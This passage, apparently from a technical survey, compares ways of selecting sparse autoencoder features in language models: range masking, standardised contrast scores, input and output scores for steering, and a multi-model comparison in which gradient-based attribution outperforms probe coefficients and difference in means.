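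Haider and colleagues also applied range masking to autoencoder features, using Gemma 2 2B and DBPedia-14. From the features active on at least 10% of a category's examples, they took the 20% with the highest activations. With an autoencoder of about 16,000 features, this gave 81 features per category. Masking these features completely raised perplexity by 9.5, whereas masking only the ranges raised it by 1.0. Haider and colleagues infer that the features still mix related concepts. But selecting by activation size may have picked features with high activations on most text, so this result has the same two possible explanations as the overlap on IMDB.

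#### Contrast scores for features

A difference in means depends on scale for features as well as neurons. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects features by their absolute difference in mean activation and notes that normalising by each feature's mean activation would be more robust.

Standardising doesn't guarantee that a feature represents the intended concept, though. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that many of the "reasoning" features that rank highest by Cohen's d respond to particular words. Inserting a few of each feature's most activating tokens into non-reasoning text activated 45 to 90% of the selected features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did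 not.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose that reasoning texts share a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", but vary in many other directions. A penalty on active features then tends to preserve the cue and suppress the variation, because each varying direction contributes too little to offset the penalty. The proof uses a simplified model, so it shows how the problem could arise but doesn't establish that it caused these results.

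#### Features that respond and features that influence

Arad and colleagues scored features in Gemma 2 in two ways, both based on the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how likely one of the 20 is to be the next token when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt.

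Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 that activates on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and amplifying it did not produce coherent text about the concept. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it led the model to write about hair. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, but removing features with low output scores also improved steering within the late layers.

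Arad and colleagues report that this selection improved steering on a standard benchmark two- to threefold over earlier published results. Compared with their own run without selection, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (1.2 times as high). It is also unsettled which output-based score is best. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, and this worked better for steering than the output score on all three models tested.

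*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, by Guo, Li and Chen (2026), compares scores most directly. They used four models and 11 tasks, such as naming the language spoken in a country. For each task, they selected up to ten features with each score, zeroed them on new prompts, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer. One score, which they call attribution, uses gradients to estimate this change. The table shows how much larger the effect was with features selected by attribution, in standard deviations of the log-probability.

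| Score compared with attribution | Attribution's lead | Cases in which attribution led |
|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test (closely related to AUROC) | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in means | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |

Features selected by probe coefficient had almost no effect when zeroed. Guo and colleagues explain that this can happen when two features always have the same value but later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first feature predicts the output perfectly, but changing that feature does not affect the output. Token position is another cause, because their probe read only the last token of the prompt and many features that affected the answer were active only on earlier tokens.

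Attribution's lead over the other scores came mostly from one model, Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means did as well as attribution. The comparison also favours attribution because it is the only score designed to predict the effect the test measures. The scores were used to find features related to the model's confidence in a correct answer, rather than to a labelled concept such as past tense.

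Scores that use gradients can also disagree with each other. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranked features of an image model by gradient alone and by gradient times activation, and the two rankings differed substantially. The top feature by gradient times activation was third by gradient alone.
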